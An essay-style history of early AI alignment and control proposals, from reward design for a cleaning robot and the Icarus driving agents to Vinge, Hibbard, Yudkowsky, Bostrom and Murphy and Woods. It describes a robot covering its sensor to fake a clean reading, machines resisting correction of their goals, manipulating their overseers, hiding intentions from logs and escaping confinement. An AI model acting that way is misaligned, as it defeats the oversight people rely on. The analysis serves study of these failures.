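A cleaning robot's owner might value a clean floor at 10 points. The robot cannot see the floor, but it has a dust sensor. After it sweeps, a reading of "clean" is right 95% of the time. If it covers the sensor with a cloth instead, the reading is still "clean", but the floor is clean only 10% of the time. A reward based on the reading alone would treat the two cases alike. Structural alignment fails here because the robot's action affects the floor in a way the reading does not reveal.

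Including the action in $x$ fixes this. A clean reading then earns 9.5 points after sweeping and 1 with the sensor covered. The construction is always possible because $x$ can, in the extreme case, contain everything the agent observes and does, so no action can affect the user without appearing in it.

It may also take a great deal of work. An agent with six actions and 20 yes-or-no observations has about 6.3 million combinations of action and observations, and someone has to judge the user's expected utility for each. Designers can reduce the work by finding features that are good proxies for what the user cares about, and Shapiro and Gervasio were looking for ways to do this. But a poorly chosen feature may recreate the problem of the covered sensor.

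Shapiro and Gervasio called the result the "be all you can be" guarantee. An aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise its user's utility, and the user knows this before the agent starts to learn. The guarantee is limited by the agent's abilities, so a robot that cannot sense water can still cross wet floors even if its reward function is perfectly aligned. Shapiro and Shachter therefore gave principals a way to rank the quality of behaviour they should expect from different agents.

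The guarantee also depends on accurate judgements. For example, the owner must know that a covered sensor usually means a dirty floor, although she may never have imagined that the robot would cover it. An aligned reward function also does not ensure that a learner will find the best policy or behave well while looking for it. The theorem replaces the question of whether the agent has the right goals with the question of whether someone has measured the user's wishes correctly, which people can investigate before they switch the agent on.

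### Legal options and preferences

Shapiro's practical work relied on what he and Pat Langley had called the separation hypothesis in 2002. It holds that an effective way to build intelligent agents is to encode the legal options separately from the preferences over them. In a chess program, for example, the rules determine which moves are legal and a separate scoring function ranks them.

Icarus, a programming language for agents, applied the idea to simulated driving on an endless three-lane motorway with several hundred other cars. The program listed reactions in order of priority, starting with an emergency brake if a collision was imminent. Where the program allowed several options, such as changing lane or slowing down, the agent learned from rewards which to choose. Shapiro and Gervasio report what happened when four agents learned with the same driving program but different rewards:

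- The airport driver lost reward whenever it departed from its target speed.
- The safe driver lost reward when a collision with the car ahead or behind came close.
- The goldfish driver, which had an imaginary fishbowl as luggage, lost reward for every change of speed or lane.
- The reckless driver gained reward from near misses and, like the airport driver, lost it for departing from its target speed.

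The safe driver kept the longest distance from the car in front, while the reckless driver sought out close encounters. But the reckless driver was not free to run into the car ahead, because it had to brake in an emergency whatever its preferences. Shapiro and Gervasio concluded that designers could write reward functions freely, since the legal options would keep behaviour within bounds.

Safety therefore depends entirely on the list of options, and the goldfish driver shows that an agent can behave dangerously while choosing only from that list. Its reward was supposed to make it drive gently, but it followed other cars the most closely, because a driver rewarded for avoiding changes in speed tends to close in on the car in front. If that car braked, a real fishbowl would be at risk.

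Limiting the options also made learning much faster. An agent that could choose any action in any situation had more than 20,000 state-action pairs to evaluate, while the structured agent had 24 and learned about 100 times as quickly. Shapiro and Gervasio had expected the structured agent to end up with less reward, since it could express fewer policies, but it was still ahead after 250,000 steps. The unrestricted agent could in principle have matched it, but had too many options to search in a reasonable time. In Perkins and Barto's tests, by contrast, the restricted agent finished slightly worse than the unrestricted one.

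So far, users had no influence on an Icarus agent after the designer had finished it. Shapiro and Gervasio proposed to let them correct it while it was working. A passenger in an automated limousine might say "Slow down!" when the car was about to cruise. If slowing down was legal, the car would obey, and it would also adjust its preferences. With $z$ for the list of numbers that describe the traffic, $w$ for the weights that give each action its value and $\eta$ for the size of the adjustment, the standard rule is

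$$w_{\text{slow}} \leftarrow w_{\text{slow}} + \eta z, \qquad w_{\text{cruise}} \leftarrow w_{\text{cruise}} - \eta z.$$

After enough corrections, slowing down scores higher than cruising in similar traffic. Gervasio had used a variant of this rule in INCA, a scheduling assistant for accidents involving hazardous materials, which learned from the schedules its users picked. The limits on legal actions would also apply to the passenger, so an impatient passenger could not teach the car to skip the emergency brake.

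They planned to measure disapproval by how often the passenger corrected the car, and predicted that corrections would become less frequent as the car learned the passenger's preferences. They also planned a questionnaire, which was sensible because a passenger might stop correcting the car for another reason, such as falling asleep.

By 2004 Shapiro was presenting alignment as a general method for building agents that provably act in their users' best interests. He argued that people hesitate to deploy autonomous systems because of poor communication, and that an agent with a better representation of its user's interests would not cause unintended effects. That claim is broader than the theorem supports, since an agent that knows exactly what its user wants can still lose her file if a tape fails.

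Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had proposed another route to a user's values in 2000, called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Reversing the usual task, the program starts with observed behaviour and looks for rewards that would make that behaviour the best. The user does not have to answer millions of questions, but the same behaviour can fit many different rewards. A person who always walks around a freshly mopped hall may want to protect the floor or may be afraid of slipping. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good, so the program needs further assumptions to choose a reward. A program that assumes people act optimally can also mistake their failings for preferences, for example by concluding that someone who keeps forgetting to back up her files does not care about losing them.

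Researchers used inverse reinforcement learning for longer than they used Shapiro and Shachter's construction. A cooperative version of it was later the core of a mathematical framework for value alignment, described in a project abstract published by the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on the risks of advanced technology.

### The Safe Learning Agents symposium

Shapiro and Shachter presented their paper at AAAI's spring symposium on safe learning agents, held in Palo Alto, California, on 25–27 March 2002. The ten papers listed in AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* also include one on adjustable autonomy and one on reinforcement learning with Lyapunov functions. The contributors agreed that learning could make an agent dangerous but disagreed about which kind of learning to trust and what "safe" meant.

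One contributor rejected reinforcement learning altogether, arguing that a learning agent is safe if people can predict and analyse the behaviour it learns. In reinforcement learning, the contributor argued, behaviour emerges from many small numerical adjustments, and nobody can tell from these what the agent has learned. The contributor recommended logic-based methods instead, such as inductive logic programming, which learns explicit rules from examples.

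This complaint is reasonable for a learner with no restrictions, but it does not apply to every learner. Perkins and Barto proved a guarantee that held whatever their agent learned to choose. A designer who can find suitable options can therefore analyse them in advance instead of having to understand what the agent has learned.

Another symposium paper gave evidence that explicit rules are not enough either. It defined a safe agent as one that people can predict and whose behaviour matches their mental model of it. Most people expect practice to improve performance, so an agent should at least remain able to solve the problems it could solve before. The paper tested Blackbox, a successful planning program that used FOIL, a method for learning logical rules, to guide its search. When Blackbox learned incrementally, as an agent must if it has to apply its lessons almost at once, it solved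 far fewer problems, even though people could read the rules it had learned.

Predictability also differs from harmlessness. An agent that deletes every file it has not backed up is easy to predict, but it would fail Shapiro and Shachter's test, which concerns the user's interests. A perfectly aligned agent could fail the test of predictability if it found ways to help that nobody expected.

Bryson and Hauser (2002), in *What Monkeys See and Don't Do*, used yet another definition of safety. They compared competent behaviour to an island surrounded by useless and hazardous alternatives, and argued that a safe agent should adapt only enough to explore the island. They suggested that animals' failures to learn might sometimes protect them. Pigeons, for instance, can learn to peck for food and to flap their wings to avoid a shock, but not the other way round. Rats associate poison with tastes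 and smells, but shocks with sights and sounds.

For artificial agents, Bryson and Hauser recommended dividing the program into modules, each of which can learn only what its own task requires. A grasping robot might learn how its motors wear and where objects usually are, but store these in separate modules with different forms of memory. They reasoned that a designer can guarantee new behaviour in advance only by checking every change the agent is likely to learn, which is feasible only if the range of changes is small. Gordon's agents could learn a wider range of changes because they checked each one after making it, but they sometimes had to wait for the result.

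The animal evidence supports this proposal only weakly. Bryson and Hauser report that researchers first took such limits to be barriers against dangerous associations, but later found that animals have specialised systems for forming useful ones. A pigeon's inability to learn some associations may therefore be a by-product of what it learns well, rather than a form of protection. The argument from verification does not depend on this evidence, and it applies to any agent whose designer wants to finish checking it before it starts to learn.

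## Proposals for controlling superintelligent machines, 1993 to 2004

Nobody could check in advance everything that a machine far more intelligent than its designers might learn, which is the kind of check Bryson and Hauser wanted. Vernor Vinge, Bill Hibbard, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom wrote about such machines between 1993 and 2004. Vinge doubted that people could control them at all. The other three thought such machines might be safe with the right goals, but disagreed about how to choose those goals and what to do if the choice was wrong.

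### Vinge on rules and competition

Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He started from Good's intelligence explosion but thought that Good had ignored its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be a tool of people, any more than people are tools of rabbits.

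In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler had argued that people could use superintelligent machines safely if they confined them or built rules into them. Vinge rejected both methods. He thought confinement impractical because a mind much faster than its keepers would eventually get around it. He also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so people competing with one another would develop the more dangerous kind. He expected a legal ban to fail for a similar reason, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

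Vinge's argument assumes that rules reduce ability, but the evidence from simple agents is mixed. Restrictions slightly worsened the final performance of Perkins and Barto's agent but improved the performance of Shapiro's. If most of the actions that a rule removes are useless, the agent loses little and has fewer actions to search. A superintelligent machine might not need a smaller search, but Vinge offered no evidence either way.

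The argument also depends on who pays for accidents. Suppose a restricted machine earns its owner 100 a day. An unrestricted one earns 110, but on one day in a thousand it causes damage of 50,000, which averages 50 a day. An owner who has to pay for the damage nets 60 a day on average and does better with the restricted machine. If other people bear the loss, the unrestricted machine is more profitable for its owner. Liability laws like those Clarke had asked for could therefore give restricted machines the advantage, but only where courts can enforce them and only if someone survives the accident to bring a claim.

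Vinge also considered making people more intelligent through better networks and interfaces with computers. He had hoped this would be clearly safer, but concluded only that it might give people more options. An informal reviewer pointed out that it could create a "rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that evolution had taught people to see competition as deadly. He thought a creature built from scratch might be more benign, and that people were still free to set the initial conditions, but he did not say what those should be.

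### Hibbard's machines that value happiness

Hibbard proposed to start the machine off with a love of all humans. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws are inevitably ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He compared governing a machine by laws to building intelligence from hand-written rules, an approach he thought did not work.

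Hibbard argued that intelligence requires learning, and that a learner needs values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. In people, these values are emotions. He proposed giving machines values in two stages. First, fairly simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into a more complex machine, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were unhappy. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and would value those predictions too. It would have no values in its own interest, because people would not understand its thoughts well enough to deal with conflicts between its interests and theirs.

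Hibbard himself saw the danger in using a single number such as average happiness. If four people score 8 and a fifth scores 2, the average is 6.8, and it rises to 8 if the fifth person dies. He wanted the machine to be like a mother who values each child and focuses her energy where it is needed. This is also hard to express in numbers. A machine that maximised the score of the least happy person would raise that score from 2 to 8 by killing the fifth person. To prevent that, the designer has to keep the dead in the calculation, with a lower score than anyone living.

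In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002), Hibbard suggested that the machine might handle people's conflicting wishes by simulating human social interactions in detail and learning from the simulations. He connected this to the standard reinforcement learning problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward.

The main objection is that the machine is rewarded for signs of happiness, which it might produce without making anyone happy. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave the example of a machine that learns to make people smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

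This could happen even with a very accurate recogniser. Suppose the recogniser wrongly gives a score of 100 to one in every million arrangements of matter, although these contain no happiness, and the best genuine arrangement scores 10. A machine that picks the highest score from ten random arrangements has about a one in 100,000 chance of encountering such an error. If it chooses from ten million, it will encounter about ten and will almost certainly pick one. Shapiro and Shachter's condition of structural alignment fails here, as it did for the robot that covered its dust sensor, because smiles are good evidence of happiness when people smile of their own accord but not when the machine manufactures them.

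After Yudkowsky criticised the 2001 proposal directly, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never said his recogniser should use neural networks like the ones that failed in the US Army experiments Yudkowsky discussed. He also argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligent machine, its recogniser would be more accurate than a person, and no person mistakes a tiny picture for a happy human being. This answers the literal example of the tiny pictures, but it does not rule out a machine using drugs to keep real people smiling.

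By then Hibbard had revised the proposal in a paper for an AAAI symposium in autumn 2004, replacing the fixed recogniser with one that continues to learn. One set of processes learns to recognise people and their happiness, and the people it currently recognises confirm or correct the results. Another set learns how to act and takes its rewards from the first. People could then tell the machine that smiley faces do not count. But the machine's actions also affect the people who correct it, so it might get more reward by persuading them to accept a lower standard. Anyone the machine fails to recognise as a person cannot correct it, which is the problem Clarke had found with definitions of "human".

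### Goals that the machine treats as hypotheses

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed MIRI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked how a machine could recover if its programmers had given it the wrong goals. He used "Friendly AI" to mean machines that make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them. He ruled out safeguards that relied on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such safeguards would fail as the machine improved. To be cautious, he also assumed that nobody could restrain the machine by force.

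Yudkowsky questioned an Asimov-style law that no machine may ever kill a person, though he acknowledged its instinctive appeal. He pointed out that people might not call a doctor unfriendly for giving a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who had asked for it with informed consent. No list of instructions could cover every situation, so the machine would have to work out for itself what a friendly action was.

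A machine that is certain of its goals has a reason to prevent anyone from correcting them. For example, a machine might have goals G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers might decide that G3 was a mistake. The machine predicts that its future actions will serve all three goals if it keeps them, but only G1 and G2 if it lets the programmers remove G3. It resists the change because it judges it by its current goals.

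Machines do not defend their subgoals in this way. A cleaning robot that plans to reach the kitchen through the hall drops the plan when it learns that the hall is blocked, because the hall mattered only as a way to the kitchen. Yudkowsky wanted top-level goals to be open to revision in the same way. In his design, which he called *external reference semantics*, the machine pursues something outside itself, Friendliness, and treats its current description of Friendliness as a hypothesis that may be wrong. The programmers' statements are evidence about Friendliness, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature.

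In his worked example, the machine is 90% sure that an action X is Friendly. If it is, the programmers will say so 80% of the time and will almost never say the opposite. If it is not, they will object 90% of the time and wrongly approve 1% of the time. Otherwise they say nothing. Out of 100,000 possible cases, this gives:

| Programmers' response | X is Friendly | X is not Friendly | Resulting probability that X is Friendly |
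|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| Object | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Say nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single objection from the programmers is enough to reverse the machine's opinion, and the machine has a reason to keep them able to object. Suppose Friendliness could mean either of two things, and the machine has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50% chance if it does not. Asking serves Friendliness better whichever meaning is right, so the machine has nothing to gain by cutting off contact with them.

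Yudkowsky warned that attaching a probability to each goal was not enough. If the probability is only a number that changes when certain signals arrive, the machine may pursue the signals. In one of his imaginary dialogues, a machine concludes that its real goal is the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, and decides to rewire the programmer's brain to maximize that satisfaction. Yudkowsky proposed that the machine instead regard its goals as something that should result from what a sane programmer wants. It would then treat an instruction as meaningful only because the programmer usually knows what he wants. Because asking takes a few seconds and a mistake might destroy the Midwest, it would also learn to check before doing anything drastic.

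He also proposed a "flight recorder", which would store enough data on tamper-proof media for people to reconstruct the machine's state at any moment. A machine that hid its intentions would then have to defeat both existing analysis tools and any developed later. He expected that only very rich projects could afford this. The cheaper version was a readable log of the machine's thoughts, which would help only if the intention to hide something appeared in the log before the hiding began.

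Yudkowsky's design works less well as the machine becomes more confident. Suppose a Friendly action gains 1 point, an unfriendly one loses 100, and waiting for a reliable answer loses 0.1. Asking the programmers is then worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 0.1%. In the example in the table, one approval leaves a chance of 0.14%, so the machine asks again. A second independent approval cuts the chance to about 0.002%, and the machine acts. That is sensible if the approvals are independent. But if the programmers tend to miss the same problems, the second approval adds almost no information, and the machine stops asking too soon.

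There is also a circularity, because the machine's only reason to believe that the programmers know about Friendliness is that they told it so. Yudkowsky admitted that this problem was real and unavoidable, but did not think it fatal. He hoped that any machine with enough of the right structure and content would reach the same answer about Friendliness, whichever team built it.

### Bostrom's top goal and the paperclips

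Bostrom (2003), a philosopher at Oxford, cited Yudkowsky's text in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* but drew a different conclusion from the fact that machines protect their goals. He argued that the choice of the first superintelligent machine's top goal might decide the whole human future. He reasoned that the machine would probably be very powerful, because it would plan better than people and develop new technologies, and that it might have no rival able to stop it. He also argued that it would not deliberately change its top goal. If its goal is X and it expects that adopting Y instead would make X less likely, it has a reason to keep X. The designers therefore could not correct a mistake later unless the machine allowed it.

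The same reasoning made Yudkowsky's machine protect G3, but Bostrom saw an advantage in it. He argued that a machine that began with a friendly goal would not choose to give it up, just as a friend who cares about you wants to go on caring about you. He recommended building the machine with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, so that this argument would apply.

His paperclip example shows what could happen if the goal is wrong. A team of well-meaning programmers makes a serious mistake and gives the machine the top goal of making paperclips. It converts the earth and then increasing parts of space into paperclip factories. The machine would do this without hating people, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal.

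The error is the same as in Wiener's bottle factory, but Wiener's owner could still stop production, so he lost only his business. Bostrom's machine also differs from Weld and Etzioni's planner, which stops when it reaches a stated condition. The planner would stop after a thousand paperclips if that were its goal, but Bostrom's machine never stops because its goal is to make as many as possible.

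The stability that Bostrom valued protects a mistaken goal as well as a friendly one. He suggested that designers could sometimes avoid defining the goal in detail by asking the machine to estimate how people would judge the possible outcomes after thinking about them for a very long time with better memory and intelligence. This would reduce the harm from a badly worded request, but, like Good's idea of asking the machine to solve the problems of ethics, it works only if the machine already has a goal that makes it answer honestly.

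The argument for stability covers only deliberate changes, so a machine that rewrote its own program could still lose its goal through a bug. It also requires the machine to have a definite top goal, and Bostrom conceded that people may not have one.

Despite these dangers, Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them from other dangers, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology. Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, that superintelligence carries a 30% risk, and that a successful superintelligence removes the risk from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 30%. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both risks, for a total of $1 - 0.8 \times 0.7 = 44\%$. But if the extra time allowed researchers to cut the risk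 from superintelligence to 10%, the total would be $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 28\%$, and waiting would be slightly better. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on how much safety research the extra time would produce, which he did not estimate.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Bostrom left open how to define friendliness, and Yudkowsky proposed an answer the following year. He distinguished what people ask for from what he called their *volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A machine that gave him box A would do what he said without helping him. His volition is box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

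Yudkowsky wanted the machine to start by carrying out the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind. It would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes that agreed. He listed three quantities that limit how far the machine can trust an estimate:

- *Spread* is the degree to which someone's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable.
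- *Muddle* is the degree to which they contradict themselves. A person might not want a banana if he got one, but complain if he did not.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people held them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely for reasons nobody can now understand, the machine should stop anyone from destroying cheesecakes, but should not encourage people to fill their lives with them. Within two days of writing these rules, he had decided that they probably belonged in a later system, because in the first one they might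 make it too hard to replace a bad starting design.

This design was meant as a starting point. The machine would work out what people would want in its place, which might be a different machine, a set of laws or nothing at all. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine was meant to fail visibly and safely.

Yudkowsky preferred this to a list of principles because people care about hundreds of things. Even if a machine were correctly given ten of them, it would ignore the rest, and might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. A list would also preserve the moral errors of the people who wrote it. He pointed out that slavery had once seemed normal, and that something people do today might horrify later generations as much as slavery horrifies people now.

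He also thought his method gave rival groups less reason to fight over the machine. He imagined terrorists who were programming a superintelligent machine and feared making a mistake. They might ask what they would advise an enemy in the same position, who would never agree to build in their religion. The best advice the enemy might accept would be to include all of humanity, and the terrorists could then follow it themselves.

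The most serious objection Yudkowsky discussed was that the extrapolated majority might be selfish. The procedure would not prevent 80% of humanity from agreeing to deprive the other 20% of their say. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but would not write a bill of rights into the machine, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. He suggested instead that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome before the machine put it into effect, with the power to switch the machine off but not to change the result. This would protect against an outcome that horrified the judge, but Yudkowsky noted that the future would contain something to horrify anyone alive now, just as America in 2000 would have horrified people in 1800. The judge would have to tell moral progress from disaster without the understanding that the extrapolation was meant to supply.

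The programmers also have more influence than the name suggests, because they must decide what counts as thinking faster or becoming a better person. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different final results. He gave no method for the extrapolation, and said it was harder to design a framework that would not wipe out humanity than to choose what the machine should do. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, recommends the idea only to people extremely confident that they can align a very advanced machine with a complicated goal.

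By 2004 Yudkowsky regarded much of his earlier writing as out of date. He complained that nothing he had tried to write in the previous three years still matched his thinking when he published it. His earlier work had avoided the question of what Friendliness was and concentrated on how a goal system could accept correction. In the 2001 text he treated Friendliness as something outside the machine that it could discover, and he hoped that all well-built machines would find the same answer. By 2004 he thought it unlikely that a single grand theory of morality was waiting to be found, so people would have to decide for themselves. Extrapolated volition was his description of how a machine could estimate what they would decide. He still wanted a machine that could recover from its programmers' mistakes. In 2006 Hibbard quoted a note from a newer text by Yudkowsky, in which he asked people who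 linked to *Creating Friendly AI* to link to the newer text instead.

### Publication and citations

None of these texts appeared in a research journal on artificial intelligence, and there is little sign of formal peer review.

| Work | Where it appeared | Evidence of review | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Symposium sponsored by NASA and the Ohio Aerospace Institute; later *Whole Earth Review* | Informal reviewers | 30 items, nine of them fiction |
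| Hibbard, 2001 | Column in *Computer Graphics* | None | No reference list |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | The Singularity Institute | Public comments on a draft | 20 items, including evolutionary psychology and novels |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Volume from a systems research institute | Not stated | 10 items, including Vinge and Yudkowsky |
| Yudkowsky, 2004 | The Singularity Institute | None | Credits a novel, Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, with starting him on the idea |

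Hibbard also published a book on his proposal with Kluwer Academic/Plenum in 2002, according to a publication list from SSEC, his research centre in Wisconsin. Wiley-Blackwell reprinted Bostrom's paper in 2009 in a collection on science fiction and philosophy.

The reference lists of Vinge, Bostrom and *Creating Friendly AI* (in the edition that MIRI later reissued) include none of the technical work on keeping agents within bounds. Yudkowsky and Bostrom could have cited Weld and Etzioni's paper, but Vinge wrote a year before it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom may have read such work without citing it, and Yudkowsky had a principled reason to set some of it aside, since a more intelligent agent would be better at finding the gaps in a user's list of dont-disturb constraints.

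Other technical results would have been useful for these proposals, such as Shapiro and Shachter's condition for safe rewards. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe's work on how long an agent should wait for a person's answer would also have been useful, because Yudkowsky's machine would have to make the same decision.

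## How the early work was received, 2005 to 2015

Writers on superintelligence made little use of the technical work on constrained agents, but in the decade after 2004, aerospace engineers developed some of Gordon's ideas and reinforcement learning researchers continued to use Heger's. Each group used a different part of the early work, so by 2015 a newcomer would have had to read in several fields to find all of it.

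### What became of the call to arms

In 2009, the volume *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* reprinted Weld and Etzioni's "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)", fifteen years after it appeared as a conference paper. The editors evidently still thought it worth reading, although it was an odd fit for a book on groups of agents because its planner assumes that only the agent itself changes the world. The reprint is not evidence that anyone had built the planner in the meantime.

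Gordon's work has clearer successors. *Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents* (Spears, 2006), which she published under the name Diana Spears, presented her results on safe learning steps again in a series of NASA monographs. The chapter cites Weld and Etzioni and Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws. It also cites a 1991 magazine article by Peter Turney called "Controlling super-intelligent machines", so at least one specialist in constrained agents knew of writing on superintelligent ones.

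In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser interviewed her for MIRI and asked who had built on this research. She named three main offshoots:

- After she gave a talk at NASA's Ames research centre around 2000, researchers there began to check adaptive systems while they ran. Instead of properties in temporal logic, they used properties from control theory, such as stability. One later NASA project aimed to keep aircraft flying safely in unexpected conditions.
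- At SRI International, a research institute in California, John Rushby continued with model checking and later moved towards monitoring a system's performance in operation.
- At the University of Southern California, Milind Tambe's group combined safety constraints with adjustable autonomy.

She also mentioned a group that had worked on incremental rechecking since 2005, and a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA in which two of her students applied safety constraints to planners. This is her own account, and people can easily overestimate their influence. The earliest paper she knew of on this topic from Tambe's group dated from 2006, but Pynadath and Tambe had published their response to Weld and Etzioni in 2001. She may not have considered that paper part of her own line of research. If she missed it, even two of the few groups that responded to Weld and Etzioni were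 not following each other's work closely.

Her own views had changed too. In 2000 she objected to relying on run-time checks, but in the interview she said that she had always found logic-based methods hard to scale to complex problems and had leaned towards run-time checking over her career. She still quoted the half-billion-fold speed-up without mentioning its limits.

She now thought the most urgent problem was how a system could repair itself, which she had left open in 2000. She and her husband had developed swarms of robots that move as if physical forces acted between them. If something disturbs the formation, each robot makes a small local adjustment and the formation recovers, though not necessarily in the best arrangement. She suggested putting a monitor above such a controller when a task needed strict guarantees. The forces between robots would not help with harder repairs, however,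 such as replacing a lander's broken transmitter.

### Duties for people instead of robots

Meanwhile, machine ethics was becoming a separate subject. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* traces the term to a 1987 article by Mitchell Waldrop, who wanted a theory and practice of machine ethics "in the spirit of Asimov's three laws". Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2008) and an anthology, *Machine Ethics* (2011), followed the 2005 symposium. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes the field's aim as AI systems that make appropriate moral choices. Weld and Etzioni had left those choices to the user, so their method was of little use to someone who wanted the machine itself to judge what deserved protection.

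In a 2009 essay, Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, who worked on human–machine systems at Ohio State University, argued that the biggest problem with Asimov's First Law is that it makes the robot responsible for safety. They wanted people to hold that responsibility. Legally a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. After an accident, people look for whoever set the machine up wrongly or failed to stop it.

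Murphy and Woods also doubted that existing robots could obey Asimov's laws. A robot cannot avoid injuring people unless it recognises them, and many robots of the time detected people only by heat and movement, which works in restricted settings. To obey orders, a robot must understand open-ended speech and gestures. Self-protection was easier, yet many expensive robots lacked it. Engineers had known since the 1960s how to make a robot refuse a command that would drive it into an obstacle, but this requires extra sensors. Murphy and Woods thought customers were overconfident that nothing unusual would happen, and so would not pay for the sensors.

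Their alternative laws, slightly shortened, are:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as this allows a smooth transfer of control to others and is consistent with the first two laws.

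The first law led to advice that developers should write a formal safety plan and fit a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that shows what the robot was doing when something went wrong. They should also expect ordinary failures. Wireless links often dropped out, but it was still not standard for robots to return home when they lost the signal. Murphy and Woods criticised a culture among roboticists of asking for forgiveness instead of permission. For example, in 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to cross the United States in a self-driving car without all the necessary permits, and had to stop in Kansas.

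The second law deals with one of Clarke's cases, in which an intruder disables a robot guard by ordering it to wait. The intruder has no authority over the guard, so the guard can ignore him. The third law concerns the problem Tambe's group had studied in the Electric Elves, but Murphy and Woods did not assume that the person should always have the final say. For instance, an aircraft's computer may be right to prevent the pilot from overriding it when a situation calls for very short reaction times.

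Murphy and Woods's laws move the duty from robots to people, which makes it enforceable, since a court can penalise a company but not a robot. But their laws are not much more precise than Asimov's. "Appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "harm", and requiring the highest standards helps only if somebody has written standards for the case. Murphy and Woods also acknowledged the irony that robots need to be better at perceiving people and cooperating with them to satisfy these laws.

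Clarke had already called for designers to have duties and for legislation on responsibility. Murphy and Woods cited him as one of the few people to have discussed whether robots could follow Asimov's laws. They did not cite Weld and Etzioni, Gordon, or Pynadath and Tambe, who had all tried to implement a version of the First Law in a program. They also used the phrase "transfer of control", which Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe had used for their strategies, but did not mention that work.

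### What later histories and surveys included

Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, covers only ideas about AI as a potential catastrophe and stops in 1993, before nearly all the technical papers appeared. The absence of work on constrained agents from it is therefore not good evidence of neglect. The timeline also leaves out Wiener's 1960 article, which warned about machines that direct a nuclear war. That omission is more significant, although Muehlhauser did call his list incomplete. According to Timelines Wiki, in 2013 Jonah Sinick pointed out similarities between Wiener's article and Yudkowsky's thinking.

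In a comment below the timeline, one reader doubted that such history was worth Muehlhauser's time, since it seemed to give little help in deciding what to do next. Someone, apparently Muehlhauser, replied that history could reduce hero worship, and that there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea he had not met elsewhere, though he had not found one. But his search covered work only up to 1993, so it could not have found dont-disturb constraints or Gordon's theorems. By 2014 he was interviewing Spears and John Fox about their work.

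Other histories of AI risk omit the same work with less justification. *History of AI Risk Thought*, a wiki article by pedrochaves and others based on Muehlhauser's series, continues past 1993 to Yudkowsky and machine ethics but names none of the agent research of the 1990s. Timelines Wiki's editors tried to cover scientific speculation before 2000 as fully as possible, but they also omit Clarke, Weld and Etzioni, and Gordon. They summarize 1950 to 2000 as a period of scientific speculation and fiction, a description that fits Gordon's proofs and timed experiments poorly.

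Two academic surveys, both dated 2015, give a better test, because their reference lists show what specialists considered relevant.

| Survey | Subject | Early works it cites | Examples it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | Responses to catastrophic risk from AI with general intelligence | Asimov (1942), Good (1965), Clarke (1993, 1994), Hibbard (2001), Yudkowsky (2001, 2004), Bostrom (2003) | Altman (1999), Fox and Das (2000), Bryson and Hauser (2002) |
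| García and Fernández | Safe reinforcement learning | Heger (1994), Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), and a 1992 report by Altman | Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), Gordon (2000), Pynadath and Tambe (2001), Perkins and Barto (2001, 2002) |

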